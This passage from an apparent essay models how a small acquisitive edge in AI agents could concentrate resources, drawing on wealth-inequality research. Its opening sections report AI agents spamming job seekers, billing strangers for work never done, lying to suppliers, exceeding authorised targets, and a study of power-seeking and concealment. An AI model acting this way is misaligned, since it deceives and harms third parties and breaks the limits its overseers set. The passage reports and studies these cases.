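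Models have done much worse with real businesses. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and spammed them so heavily that one complained publicly. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, then billed strangers $12,431 for work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately, so nobody knows whether anyone would have paid. Together, the seven agents earned nothing and spent almost $3,200, mostly on computing. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

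A later test with stricter rules had a similar result. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five online businesses at the end of November 2026, selling things such as calls from Santa and same-day funeral programmes. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 in capital and that the rules banned unsolicited messages. All 15 businesses lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, not counting computing costs.

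Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but advertised so heavily that it lost $203 per business on average. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the Vending-Bench leader, sold nothing, spent little and lost only $89 per business, which put it first. Turnover multiplies an agent's profit or loss on each dollar, so an agent with an urge to do more business will fall behind one that does nothing as long as these businesses lose money on every dollar they spend.

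Seventy-seven hours is a very short time to run a business, and many human founders would also be losing money at that point. According to Faisal, Andon Labs thinks that models are getting close to being able to run a profitable business on their own. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. If a later model closes that gap, the same tendency to spend on advertising could turn from a handicap into an advantage.

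### Acquiring without being told

In all of these business tests, the agents had instructions to make money. The available evidence suggests models rarely overreach unprompted, at least in tests.

*SysAdmin* (2026) tested leading models for several kinds of power-seeking, including resource acquisition, attempts to gain autonomy and concealment. A language model judged the records and flagged 1.82% of the runs. It also flagged all 40 runs in which the instructions explicitly told the models to acquire extra privileges and expand their role, so it could evidently detect the behaviour. People who checked a sample of its verdicts disagreed with 11 of 51 flags and found no missed cases. The true rate of unprompted power-seeking is therefore probably below 1.82%, and the rate for resource acquisition alone must be lower still.

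The edge depends on how much an agent gains when it overreaches, as well as how often it does so. Suppose an agent gained an extra 10% in 1.82% of its cycles and nothing extra in the others. Its average edge would be about 0.17%, and a group of such agents would go from 1% to half of all resources in about 2,650 cycles. But *SysAdmin* counted how often models tried to gain power, and many attempts would bring in nothing or get the agent shut down.

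Dispositions also vary widely between models, even from the same company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Overstepping isn't the same as acquiring resources, but a tendency that changes this much in one generation may not last long enough to compound. Tendencies can also get worse, as when GPT-6 Sol became the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

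Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, gave agents the means to trade and govern themselves but no economic strategy. They ran 24 small worlds, each with six identical agents based on either a GPT or a DeepSeek model. Every agent started with 38 units of energy, lost three units a day plus a small amount for each call to its model, and dropped out when its energy ran out. Agents could earn more by solving cybersecurity puzzles, but there were only three a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units.

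In the main experiment, the agents elected a leader. In six worlds the leader decided who got the puzzles, and in another six the leader was a figurehead and the system assigned them at random. Leaders with authority gave themselves more of the work, and inequality in work and energy was 0.085 higher in their worlds, on a scale from zero to one. Their control also had benefits, since fewer puzzles went unassigned and the longest stretch any agent went without work was shorter. Agents across the twelve worlds also made 86 voluntary gifts and loans of energy, many of which kept another agent from dropping out.

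Zhang and Shang then ran four worlds in which energy was displayed but running out had no consequences. Agents made only one transfer to each other, compared with 41 in the matched worlds, but they still competed for the puzzles, with 89 contested elections and 36 promises of work to other agents. This continued competition is the closest these experiments come to acquisition beyond need, though the agents may just have thought that solving puzzles was their job.

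The agents that got ahead did so by winning an office that any of them could have won, not by being more acquisitive than the others. All six agents in each world ran on the same model, so they presumably shared any acquisitive bias it had. A shared bias can give agents an edge only over parties that lack it, such as people or more restrained models.

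## The effect of chance on a small edge

The calculations so far assume that a favoured group gains the same edge in every cycle, but real returns vary. A fund that grows 1% faster than its rivals on average may beat them by 12% in one cycle and lag by 9% in the next, so for a long time its record will mostly reflect luck.

### How long luck outweighs an edge

After n cycles, an edge of e per cycle has moved the log-odds by n × e. Luck partly cancels, because good cycles offset bad ones. If luck is independent from cycle to cycle, its accumulated effect grows only with the square root of n. *Dynamics of Wealth Inequality* (Burda, Wojcieszak and Zuchniak, 2018) gives the same rule for a person's fortune. The average of the fortune's logarithm grows in proportion to time, and its spread grows with the square root of time.

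Let s be the noise, meaning the standard deviation of the change in log-odds in one cycle. After n cycles, the edge has contributed n × e and luck has typically contributed s × √n, in one direction or the other. The two are equal when

**n = (s / e)²**

With an edge of 1% and noise of 10% per cycle, the expected gain takes about 100 cycles to grow as large as the typical variation due to chance. At that point, the favoured group has still lost ground in about one case in six. After 400 cycles, it has lost ground in about 2% of cases.

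A 1% edge takes 100 cycles to stand out from luck, and a 0.1% edge takes 10,000. That is a hundred times as long, although the smaller edge takes only ten times as long to concentrate resources.

The next table shows results for the group from the opening example, which starts with 1% of resources and has an edge of 1%. Without luck, it would reach half of all resources at cycle 462. The last column gives the range in which its share falls about two times in three.

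| Noise per cycle | Cycles until the edge matches luck | Share at cycle 462 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 45% to 55% |
| 5% | 25 | 25% to 75% |
| 10% | 100 | 10% to 90% |
| 20% | 400 | 1% to 99% |

A group has less noise than its members if their luck is independent. If a hundred equal agents each have 10% noise, the group as a whole has only 1%. But if they all run on the same AI model and make the same trades, they win and lose together, and the group's noise stays at 10%.

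### Betting on a coin

An edge in knowledge is much weaker than it sounds. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, analyse a market in which traders repeatedly bet on which of two outcomes will occur. Traders divide their stakes between the outcomes in proportion to how likely they think each one is. Gamblers call this Kelly betting, after the researcher John Kelly, and it makes wealth grow fastest in the long run for anyone whose probabilities are correct.

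Suppose the bets are on a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. One trader knows this and puts $51 of every $100 on heads and $49 on tails. The other believes the coin is fair and puts $50 on each. The winning bets share the pot in proportion to their size. After heads, the informed trader's wealth relative to the other's therefore rises by a factor of 51/50, or 1.02. After tails, it falls by a factor of 49/50, or 0.98. The average change in its logarithm is

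0.51 × ln 1.02 + 0.49 × ln 0.98 ≈ 0.0002

This quantity is the relative entropy of the true probabilities with respect to the uninformed trader's beliefs. In general, it is the sum over all outcomes of each outcome's true probability times the logarithm of the ratio of its true probability to its believed probability. It is zero if the beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. When both traders are wrong, the edge is the difference between their relative entropies, so the less mistaken one wins in the long run.

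With an edge of 0.0002 per bet, the informed trader goes from 1% of the wealth to half in about 23,000 bets. The noise is 2% per bet, a hundred times the edge, so chance affects the trader's share more than the edge does for the first 10,000 bets. After 23,000 bets, chance has typically moved the log-odds of the trader's share by about 3 in either direction, so the share is between 5% and 95% about two times in three.

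If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, it is five times further from fair and the edge is 25 times larger, so the informed trader needs only about 920 bets to reach the halfway point. Reaching it is no more certain, because the noise per bet is also five times larger and the spread at the end is still about 3 units.

The edge depends on the square of the forecasting advantage because the advantage affects both how much the trader stakes and how often the bet wins. In the first example, the informed trader stakes 2% more on heads than the other trader does, and heads comes up on average two more times per hundred tosses than tails. Multiplying 2% by 2% gives an average gain of 0.04% per bet. Half of that is lost because a 2% gain followed by a 2% loss leaves the trader with slightly less than before (1.02 × 0.98 = 0.9996).

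Better terms of trade add directly to a trader's edge. A trader who trades all their wealth each cycle and gets 1% more for it than rivals do has an edge of 1%. The table shows how many cycles it takes for each kind of advantage to raise a trader's share of total wealth from 1% to half.

| Size of the advantage | Knowing the coin's true odds, in points above 50% | Getting a better price on everything sold, in per cent |
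|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,000 | 462 |
| 2 | 5,740 | 232 |
| 5 | 920 | 94 |
| 10 | 228 | 48 |

An AI model that haggles slightly better than its rivals could pull ahead much faster than one that predicts slightly better, if it can haggle over a large part of its holdings in each cycle.

Thrift also matters, and a slight difference in it can easily outweigh a slight advantage in knowledge. In Blume and Easley's model, a trader's long-run prospects depend only on how accurate their beliefs are and how patient they are, and patience determines how much of their wealth they save. Suppose the informed trader in the first example spends 1% of their wealth per round. The uninformed trader can cancel the disadvantage by spending 0.98%. An uninformed trader who starts with 1% of the wealth and spends nothing reaches half in about 470 rounds, despite never correcting their belief about the coin.

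Betting too much, however, can destroy an edge. Suppose the informed trader overbets by staking $52 on heads and $48 on tails. While the trader's share is small, the average gain per bet doubles from 0.04% to 0.08%. But the larger swings reduce growth by as much as the bigger bets add, so the edge falls to zero. With $53 on heads, the edge is about −0.0006, and the trader loses ground three times as fast as they would have gained it with the correct stakes. Blume and Easley similarly point out that expected returns do not determine who survives, when discussing earlier research in which traders with mistaken beliefs earned higher expected returns by taking extra risk.

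### Concentration when nobody has an edge

Luck can also concentrate wealth by itself. In *Entrepreneurs, Chance, and the Deterministic Concentration of Wealth*, Fargione, Lehman and Polasky (2011) modelled entrepreneurs who start with equal capital and talent. Every year, each entrepreneur reinvests everything and earns a random return drawn from the same normal distribution. A good year doesn't make the next one more likely to be good.

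Some entrepreneurs still have more good years than others, and compounding multiplies the difference. In a large population, the formula for the share of wealth that the richest 1% hold is

**top 1% share = Φ(σ√t − 2.326)**

Here σ is the standard deviation of annual returns, t is the number of years, and Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Everyone starts with equal wealth, so the richest 1% initially hold Φ(−2.326) = 1% of the total. For the richest 10%, the constant is 1.282 instead of 2.326. The formula doesn't include the average return, so wealth concentrates equally fast whether the economy is growing or shrinking. Burda and colleagues find that the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, also depends only on σ√t in such a model.

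The paper's main example gives 0.3 as the variance of returns, but it should be the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. In the example, the richest 1% go from 40% of the wealth to 90% in 100 years, roughly from year 50 to year 150. The formula gives years 48 and 145 if the standard deviation is 0.3, which matches the example, but years 14 and 43 if the variance is 0.3. The caption of another chart in the paper also gives 0.3 as the standard deviation. That is still a lot of risk, since returns would differ from the average by more than 30 percentage points in about one year out of three.

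Fargione and colleagues changed several assumptions to test whether wealth would still concentrate. Booms and recessions that hit everyone made no difference. Splitting estates between two heirs every 80 years on average didn't significantly slow concentration, and making successful entrepreneurs more likely to succeed again sped it up. A tax on only the largest inheritances stopped it.

The average return affects concentration once the model includes wages. *On the Role of Luck for the Concentration of Capital* (Vilks, 2025) simulates 100,000 families who earn wages, consume part of their wealth and pass on the rest. With an average return of 4% and a standard deviation of 20%, the richest 1% held 55% of the capital after 200 years, compared with 69% under the simpler formula. Raising the average return to 5% increased their share to 98%, and lowering it to 1% reduced it to 4%. In this model,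 wealthier families also save a larger fraction of their wealth, so early luck gives a family an edge later.

In *Instability and Concentration in the Distribution of Wealth*, Fernholz and Fernholz (2014) let identical households choose how much to invest in their own risky assets. Without redistribution, one household eventually holds virtually all wealth, and the speed depends only on how much of this individual risk the households take. If an acquisitive bias makes agents take bigger risks, it could therefore speed up concentration without giving any of them an edge.

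### Comparing luck with an edge

Under the formula, the richest 1% hold half of everything once σ√t reaches 2.326, which takes 5.41 / σ² cycles. A group that starts with 1% and has a constant edge e takes 4.595 / e cycles to reach half. The next table shows how long luck alone takes at each level of noise and the edge that would take equally long.

| Noise per agent per cycle | Cycles until luck alone gives the top 1% half | Edge that takes a 1% group to half in the same time |
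|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13,530 | 0.03% |
| 5% | 2,165 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 541 | 0.85% |
| 20% | 135 | 3.4% |
| 30% | 60 | 7.6% |

With noise of 2%, even an edge of 0.1% concentrates resources about three times as fast as luck does. With noise of 30%, luck concentrates them nearly eight times as fast as an edge of 1% does. The edge column describes a group that an observer can name in advance, while the luck column describes the luckiest 1%, who can be identified only afterwards.

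Noise also makes it hard for a lone agent to benefit from a small edge over each of its rivals. In the model of Fargione and colleagues, total wealth grows faster than the typical fortune because a few very lucky entrepreneurs raise the total. The difference is σ²/2 per cycle, where σ is the noise, or 2% when σ is 20%. An agent that grows 1% faster than each rival, apart from luck, will then typically fall behind their combined wealth by about 1% per cycle.

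A large group of such agents doesn't have this problem, because it has lucky members of its own and its total wealth keeps the full 1% edge. But that wealth also becomes increasingly concentrated in a few agents, which makes the group's results less predictable. With noise of 10%, the luckiest 1% of members hold half the group's wealth after 541 cycles.

### Whether the same holder stays on top

Biondi and Olla (2018) prove in *Financial accumulation implies ever-increasing wealth inequality* that if a fixed number of investors keep reinvesting, the largest share of wealth approaches 100%. This happens even if the investors are equally skilled, as long as their accumulated returns drift apart over time, as they do when each investor's luck is at least partly independent of the others'. Without reinvestment, luck averages out, and each investor's share settles at a level that depends on their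 starting wealth and average return.

However, the holder of the largest share can change. If nobody has an edge, the wealth stays with one investor most of the time but passes to another over very long periods. Each investor's share keeps swinging between almost nothing and almost everything.

The lead changes less often over time, because the gap between investors tends to widen and then takes longer to close. With two investors whose luck is independent from cycle to cycle, whoever is ahead at cycle 1,000 has a 75% chance of being ahead at cycle 2,000 and a 60% chance at cycle 10,000. An observer who watches for a few hundred cycles could easily mistake a lucky leader for a permanent one.

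Redistribution makes luck and lasting advantages easier to tell apart. *A mean-field theory for heterogeneous random growth with redistribution* (Bernard, Bouchaud and Le Doussal, 2025) splits each agent's growth rate into a permanent part, such as skill, and a part that fluctuates randomly. Each agent also pays a fraction of its wealth into a pool that is shared equally. If agents differ only in luck, any redistribution, however small, keeps inequality moderate in a large population. If they have permanent differences, wealth stays extremely concentrated unless redistribution exceeds a minimum rate.

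In one version of the model, permanent growth rates follow a normal distribution. Suppose the best-placed agent grows 5 percentage points a year faster than a typical one. Without luck, preventing extreme concentration requires redistributing more than 5% of wealth a year. At half that rate, the best-placed agent holds half of all wealth. Luck lowers the minimum rate because a bad streak can interrupt even the best-placed agent's growth. If luck has a standard deviation of 20% a year, the minimum is 3%, and at 30% it is about 1.4%.

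*Fluctuations and multifractality in stochastic models of interface growth and population dynamics* (Bernard, 2026) finds that when permanent differences dominate, one agent holds a large share for a long time and only a few of the best-placed agents ever replace it. When luck is stronger, the leader changes often, and many well-placed agents can take the top position. A long-lasting leader is therefore evidence of a lasting advantage in an economy with some redistribution, but could easily be the result of luck in an economy without it.

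### What a large share reveals about bias

Picking out the winner afterwards makes luck look like skill. Suppose 10,000 agents have identical prospects and noise of 10% per cycle. After 400 cycles, luck has typically moved the natural logarithm of each agent's holdings by 2 units. The luckiest agent will be about 7.7 units ahead of the median agent and hold some 2,200 times as much. Dividing 7.7 by 400 gives an apparent edge of 1.9% per cycle, although the true edge is zero. An agent with a real edge of 1% and average luck would be only 4 units ahead.

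Results over another 400 cycles are better evidence of an edge. The lucky winner is not expected to gain on the median agent in that time, while an agent with a 1% edge should gain another 4 units. Luck could still move either by 2 units, so even this test will sometimes give the wrong answer.

A faster method is to choose the agents before seeing the results. Researchers could compare 10,000 agents with an acquisitive bias to 10,000 otherwise similar agents without one. If each agent's luck is independent, the difference between the two groups' average growth has noise of 0.14% per cycle, so an edge of 1% would be detectable in a single cycle. If the agents are copies that make the same trades, the test could take hundreds of cycles.

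Researchers can also measure how much concentration comes from luck alone in the same system, as Pilgrim and colleagues did by running their market without payments. Only concentration beyond that baseline needs another explanation.

Even a proven edge may not come from a bias, as the informed trader in the coin example shows. To attribute an edge to a bias, one would have to change the bias while keeping the agent's abilities, costs and opportunities the same, and see whether the agent's growth changes.

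A lack of concentration does not rule out bias either. A group that starts with 1% of resources and has an edge of 0.1% per cycle will hold only about 2.7% after 1,000 cycles if luck is neutral. With noise of 10% per cycle for the group as a whole, its share could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 40%, and it would fall outside that range one time in three.

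## Why human fortunes usually take generations

Large family fortunes often build up over several lifetimes, but each generation contains many cycles. A cycle ends when the money is free to commit again. A grocer restocks every week, and a landlord can put this year's rent towards next year's building. It would therefore be a mistake to compare a whole generation with the minutes or hours an AI agent needs for one cycle. If people reinvested only once every 30 years, a family with 1% of all wealth and an edge of 1% per cycle would need nearly 14,000 years to own half.

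Human fortunes grow slowly because even a good return leaves only a small edge after spending and the growth of everyone else's wealth. Suppose a family earns 6% a year after tax and spends 3% of its fortune, while everyone else's wealth grows by 2%. Its edge is about 1% a year, and it would have no edge if it spent 4%.

If returns typically vary by 20 points a year, luck matters more than a 2-point advantage for the first 100 years. That volatility also typically cancels a single fortune's advantage over everyone else's combined wealth.

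### Dividing an estate

If luck plays no part and a family's wealth grows 2% a year faster than everyone else's after tax and spending, the log-odds of its share rise by about 0.02 a year. Suppose that every 30 years the older generation dies and each estate is split equally between two heirs. Halving a small share lowers its log-odds by ln 2, or 0.693, which averages 0.023 a year over 30 years. Division therefore lowers each heir's share slightly more than the higher returns raise it.

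The next table shows the wealth of a family that starts with $10 million. The figures are relative to everyone else's wealth, so a constant figure means a constant position in the economy.

| Year | Heirs after the division | Family's combined wealth | Wealth of each heir |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 30 | 2 | $18.2 million | $9.1 million |
| 60 | 4 | $33.2 million | $8.3 million |
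| 90 | 8 | $60.5 million | $7.6 million |
| 120 | 16 | $110 million | $6.9 million |
| 150 | 32 | $201 million | $6.3 million |

The family as a whole keeps its full edge. If it started with 1% of all wealth, it would jointly own half after 230 years, with 128 heirs holding about 0.4% each. If it started with one millionth, it would take about 690 years to reach half.

Each heir's wealth also depends on family size and marriage. A single heir inherits the whole fortune, but with three heirs per generation, the family needs an edge of 3.7% a year just to keep each heir as rich as the parent. An heir who marries someone equally rich restores the household's wealth at once.

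A fortune's rank can depend on whether it is counted by person or by family, as with the Walton family, heirs to the founder of Walmart. Fix (2023) points out in *The Great Gatsby Curve* that none of the heirs was individually among the ten richest Americans on the *Forbes* list he used, but together they had $190 billion, which would have put them second. The joint figure is the relevant one if the heirs vote their shares as a block; otherwise, the individual figures are.

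This arithmetic is compatible with the finding of Fargione and colleagues that splitting estates hardly slows concentration, because they measured the share of wealth held by the richest 1% of a growing population, not the fortunes of particular heirs. Division halves poor estates as well as rich ones, so the gaps between families stay about as wide. Two heirs to a huge fortune will usually both remain in the top 1%, which has more members as the population grows.

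Luck also changed fortunes much more than division did in their model. With a standard deviation of 30% a year, 80 years of luck typically multiplies or divides a fortune by about 15, while the one division expected in that time only halves it.

Dividing estates equally can even create inequality if families differ in size. Patrício and Araújo (2021), in *Inheritances, social classes, and wealth distribution*, modelled a society with a fixed amount of wealth, in which children inherit equal parts and nobody earns anything. With a constant population and family sizes typical of developed countries, the Gini coefficient settles at about 0.3. Children without siblings do well in this model, but their advantage disappears as soon as they have large families.

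### How slowly better investors win

A family with better judgement than other investors should eventually own more than they do. Economists have studied how long this takes because of an old argument that markets correct themselves as investors with wrong beliefs lose their money to those with right ones.

The model in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) gives a simple answer for one case. Two traders start with equal wealth, spend nothing until the end, and invest for the fastest growth their beliefs seem to allow. One knows how fast the economy grows on average and the other is wrong by a constant amount. The accurate trader's edge per year is then

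**e = ½ × (error / volatility)²**

where the error is the mistake about annual growth and the volatility is the standard deviation of that growth. The table uses the paper's example volatility of 18%.

| Error about annual growth | Accurate trader's edge per year | Years until the mistaken trader's share falls from 50% to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.15% | 712 |
| 2 points | 0.62% | 178 |
| 5 points | 3.9% | 28 |
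| 13 points | 26% | 4 |

As with the informed bettor on the coin, the edge depends on the square of the error, so traders lose wealth quickly through large mistakes and hardly at all through small ones. The years in the last column are calculated assuming neutral luck. At the end of each period, the mistaken trader still has more than a one-in-five chance of holding over half of the wealth.

*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) studies a more general model, in which investors also consume part of their wealth. If they differ only in their beliefs, those with wrong beliefs lose out in the limit, but in Yan's calibrations the process is "excessively slow". *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices* (Easley and Yang) reports Yan's finding that a mistaken investor takes hundreds of years to lose half their share of wealth.

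Easley and Yang got a similar result for a different weakness. One of their two investors is loss-averse, so a loss on shares hurts more than an equal gain pleases. This investor avoids the stock market and misses out on its growth. Each investor starts with half of the wealth, and after 100 years the loss-averse one typically still has more than a quarter of the total. The other investor's edge is therefore at most about 1.1% a year.

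Easley and Yang also checked whether selection would look faster if each period in the model were a day instead of a year. They recalibrated the economy to daily periods, and the results did not change. A day's growth is much smaller than a year's, so dividing the same span of time into more periods doesn't increase total growth.

Small differences in thrift can reverse the outcome in both models, as in Blume and Easley's betting market. Yan found that an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong can end up dominating the market if investors' preferences differ even slightly. In Easley and Yang's model, the loss-averse investor wins in the long run if the two investors' patience differs by about 2%. An acquisitive bias that leads people to save more could therefore outweigh better judgement.

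Wealth and influence can also decline at different speeds. In an example from Kogan and colleagues, a trader who is wrong by 13 points has almost certainly lost nearly everything by year 100, but will probably still make share prices about five times as volatile as they would otherwise be, because the trader's bets on very unlikely disasters affect prices. Easley and Yang's loss-averse investor can leave the stock market to others, and so lose influence before losing much wealth.

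### Why the top changes slowly

The share held by the richest people can also rise because conditions change for everyone, for example when incomes become more volatile. In *The Dynamics of Inequality*, Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues (2016) asked how quickly such a change would affect the top share. They started from the standard model, which assumes that each person's income grows at a random rate that doesn't depend on its current level (Gibrat's law).

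In this model, the richest tenth of any top group receives the same fraction of that group's income. This fraction is 10 to the power η − 1, where η is a measure called top inequality. In the United States, η rose from 0.39 in 1973 to 0.66 in 2012, so the top 0.1%'s share of the income of the top 1% rose from about 25% to about 46%.

When conditions change, the distribution of incomes moves towards a new long-run state. If incomes have a lower limit and nobody dies, the speed is

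**λ = σ² / (8η²)**

Here λ is the fraction of the remaining gap that closes each year, σ is the standard deviation of individual income growth, and η is top inequality in the new state. The gap closes faster when incomes swing more, because people move through the ranks sooner, and more slowly when inequality is higher, because people have further to climb. With σ at 15.8% and η at 0.66, λ is 0.7% a year, and closing half the gap takes about 97 years.

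Gabaix and colleagues based their main estimates on a version of the model without the lower limit, in which people retire after 30 years on average and young workers replace them. Half of the change takes about 20 years for the distribution as a whole, 40 years for average income, and up to 100 years for measures that give most weight to the highest incomes. Generations matter because the new conditions fully affect only people who began working under them.

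The delay is easier to see in a version without luck. Suppose everyone's income starts at the same level and grows 2.2% a year faster than the economy until they retire. If income growth has only just risen to that rate, the new degree of inequality takes 105 years to reach incomes ten times the starting level. Until then, everyone with an income that high began their career before growth rose. Top incomes rise during this time, but the gaps among them stay the same.

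The standard model therefore can't explain how quickly top incomes rose in the United States after 1973. When Gabaix and colleagues raised the standard deviation of income growth from 10% to 15.8%, top incomes in the model rose far more slowly than actual top incomes had. The mismatch was smaller for wages alone.

These estimates are for incomes, but Gabaix and colleagues say that the same criticism applies to models of wealth. In their online appendix, a fortune gains on the economy at a rate of r − g − θ, where r is the return after tax, g is the growth rate of wages and θ is the fraction of wealth that people spend each year. Long-run top inequality in wealth is

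**η = (σ² / 2) / (σ² / 2 − (r − g − θ))**

where σ is now the standard deviation of returns. Suppose σ is 20% and r − g − θ rises from −2% to −1%, because returns go up by a point. Then η goes from 0.5 to 0.67, and the top 0.1% eventually hold 46% of the wealth of the top 1%, up from 32%. If the speed formula for incomes also works for wealth, half of that change takes about 60 years.

Firms pose the same puzzle. Gabaix and colleagues quote the economist Erzo Luttmer: "Gibrat implies 750-year-old firms". If all firms had the same average growth rate, a company would need centuries of ordinary luck to become as big as today's giants. Most giants are far younger, so Luttmer concluded that some firms must have had persistently higher average growth than others.

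### Founders who get rich in decades

Some people do become enormously rich within a single career. Suppose a founder's fortune grows from $1 million to $100 billion in 25 years while everyone else's wealth stays constant. This 100,000-fold increase requires an edge of 0.46 a year, or annual growth of 58%. With an edge of 0.02 a year, the same increase would take about 575 years.

Founders differ from other investors mainly in the first term of the edge formula, the advantage on each dollar committed, which is many times larger for them than for a family with a good portfolio. Their cycle is no shorter, but their turnover and retention are also high. Fargione and colleagues note that successful entrepreneurs often keep most of their wealth in the companies they lead, so nearly all of it is exposed to the advantage and most of the gains stay invested.

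An edge this large can't last. A founder who held 0.1% of a country's wealth and kept an edge of 0.46 would own half the country 15 years later. No founder of a modern company has come close to that, because a company's growth slows as it fills its market. The edge's horizon is a decade or two.

Gabaix and colleagues found that their model could match the rise in top American incomes once they added "high-growth types". These are workers who start out with incomes that grow much faster than others', for six years on average, before growth returns to normal. Their examples include Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and hedge fund managers. In the main simulation, the gap between the two types' annual income growth rates widens from 5 to 13 percentage points.

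An edge of 13 points a year multiplies an income by only about 2.2 over six years. But about one in 28 people would stay in the fast phase for 20 years if nobody retired, and their incomes would grow more than 13-fold relative to other people's. Gabaix and colleagues call their numbers suggestive because they had no precise estimate of how long fast growth lasts. The 13-point gap is plausible, since one study they cite found that average income growth differed between groups by up to 0.23 log points a year.

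Lists of the richest Americans also suggest that many large fortunes are new. Zheng (2021) reports that about 10% of the *Forbes* 400 drop off each year and newly wealthy households replace them. Only 20% of the people on the 1982 list had family on the list in 2018. That is still far more than the 2% expected if every household had the same 10% chance of leaving for good each year. Most of the households that leave are probably near the bottom of the list, while the largest fortunes last longer.

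Gomez (2023), in *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares*, used the *Forbes* list to separate the growth of existing top fortunes from the effect of people moving into and out of the top group. This movement accounted for half of the recent rise in top wealth inequality. Six men held the position of richest American between 1983 and the time of Fix's analysis.

### When the rich earn more

Concentration can also speed up if returns rise with wealth. Large investors can pay for better advice, and Vilks cites two recent studies, by Fagereng and colleagues and by Iacono and Palagi, which found that richer investors earn higher returns. A household with this advantage gets a larger edge as it grows, instead of the constant edge assumed so far.

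Kasa and Lei model investors who are unsure about the true risks of some assets. The wealthy put a larger fraction of their money into these assets, which pay more on average, so inequality reinforces itself and changes faster than in the standard model. Kasa and Lei conclude that a plausible rise in uncertainty since 1980 could explain about half of the recent increase in the share of wealth held by the richest Americans.

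Vilks tested several versions of his model. All families start equal, and each passes its capital undivided to the next generation, so the capital is never halved as it is in the table of heirs. The baseline is the case described earlier, with an average return of 4%.

| Version of the model | Share of capital held by the richest 1% after 200 years |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 55% |
| Average return rises with wealth, from 4% towards 5% | 94% |
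| Average return falls slowly for everyone, to about 2.7% | 38% |
| Wages grow by 2% a year | 30% |
| Wages grow by 4% a year | 18% |

The increase in the richest 1%'s share to 94% probably comes mostly from higher returns for savers in general, rather than from the rich earning more than others. In that version, a family earns 4.9% on average once it has ten times its starting capital, so nearly everyone who saves soon gets the higher return. If all families earn 5% from the start, the richest 1% end up with even more, 98%.

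Growing wages slow concentration because they keep adding new capital to families that have had bad luck. Lower returns on large fortunes can stop concentration. When Vilks let the average return fall from 4% towards 2% as a family grew richer, the Gini coefficient stopped rising at 0.27, but the families' total capital also stopped growing.

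## How machine speed and continuous operation shorten the calendar

The calendar time until resources concentrate is the number of cycles multiplied by the cycle time. A group that starts with 1% of resources takes 462 cycles to reach half at an edge of 1%, and 4,597 cycles at an edge of 0.1%. The table converts these counts into calendar time.

| One cycle takes | Wait with a 1% edge | Wait with a 0.1% edge |
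|---|---|---|
| A year | 462 years | 4,597 years |
| A month | 38 years | 383 years |
| A week | 9 years | 88 years |
| A day | 15 months | 13 years |
| An hour | 19 days | 6 months |

Software that completes a cycle every hour would do in under three weeks what a landlord who reinvests the rent once a year does in more than four centuries. But every row assumes the group gets its full edge in every cycle, however short. If the edge shrinks as cycles get shorter, the lower rows can be wrong by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

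### An edge per cycle or an edge per year

Faster cycles add little growth when the annual rate is fixed, as a bank deposit shows. At 10% a year, $100 becomes $110 if the bank adds interest once, at the end of the year. If the bank adds interest every day at a 365th of the annual rate, the deposit reaches $110.52, because each day's interest also earns interest. Adding interest every second would yield less than one cent more.

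Dividing a fixed yearly edge into shorter cycles does not make resources concentrate sooner. If a group gains 1% a year on everyone else because it owns better farmland, its edge per day is about 0.0027%. It needs nearly 169,000 daily cycles, or 462 years, to go from 1% of all resources to half. For the same reason, Easley and Yang's results did not change when they switched from yearly to daily periods.

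Between a full edge every day and a full edge every year, there are many intermediate cases:

| Edge per daily cycle | Gain on everyone else over a year | Time from 1% to half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38-fold | 15 months |
| 0.1% | 44% | 13 years |
| 0.01% | 3.7% | 126 years |
| 0.0027% | 1% | 462 years |

Going from yearly to daily cycles multiplies the number of cycles per year by 365. This shortens the wait as long as the edge per cycle shrinks by less than a factor of 365. If the edge shrinks to a tenth of its size, the group still reaches half of the resources about 37 times sooner.

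A faster cycle shortens the calendar only if it brings new chances to use the advantage. A trader who is good at predicting companies' quarterly results gets four chances a year per company, however often they trade. In Anthropic's market for used belongings, the stronger agents got better prices over a week. If they had closed all their deals in an hour, the price advantage per item would have been the same, and they would have had nothing left to sell. But a negotiator who meets new customers all day can use the same skill with each one until the customers run out.

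The same rule applies to how long an edge takes to outweigh luck. With an edge of 1% and noise of 10% per cycle, the accumulated gain from the edge matches the typical effect of luck after 100 cycles. If each day offers a new 1% edge with 10% noise, that takes 100 days. If 1% and 10% are yearly figures, the daily edge is 365 times smaller but the daily noise is only about 19 times smaller, so it takes 36,500 days, or 100 years.

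### The slow steps in a cycle

In an ordinary trade, an agent decides what to buy, finds a partner, agrees on terms, waits for delivery, receives payment and reinvests the money. AI can greatly speed up the decision, search, bargaining and reinvestment, but it does much less to shorten a sea voyage or a customer's 30-day payment term.

An importer might spend 10 days choosing and ordering goods, 20 days waiting for them to arrive and 30 days waiting for buyers to pay. Each cycle then takes 60 days, and 462 cycles take 76 years. An AI agent that decides a thousand times faster cuts the 10 days to about 14 minutes, but the cycle still takes 50 days, and 462 cycles take 63 years. Speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part used to take, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

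| Change to the importer's business | Cycle time | 462 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 76 years |
| Decisions a thousand times faster | 50 days | 63 years |
| Buyers pay within a day | 31 days | 39 years |
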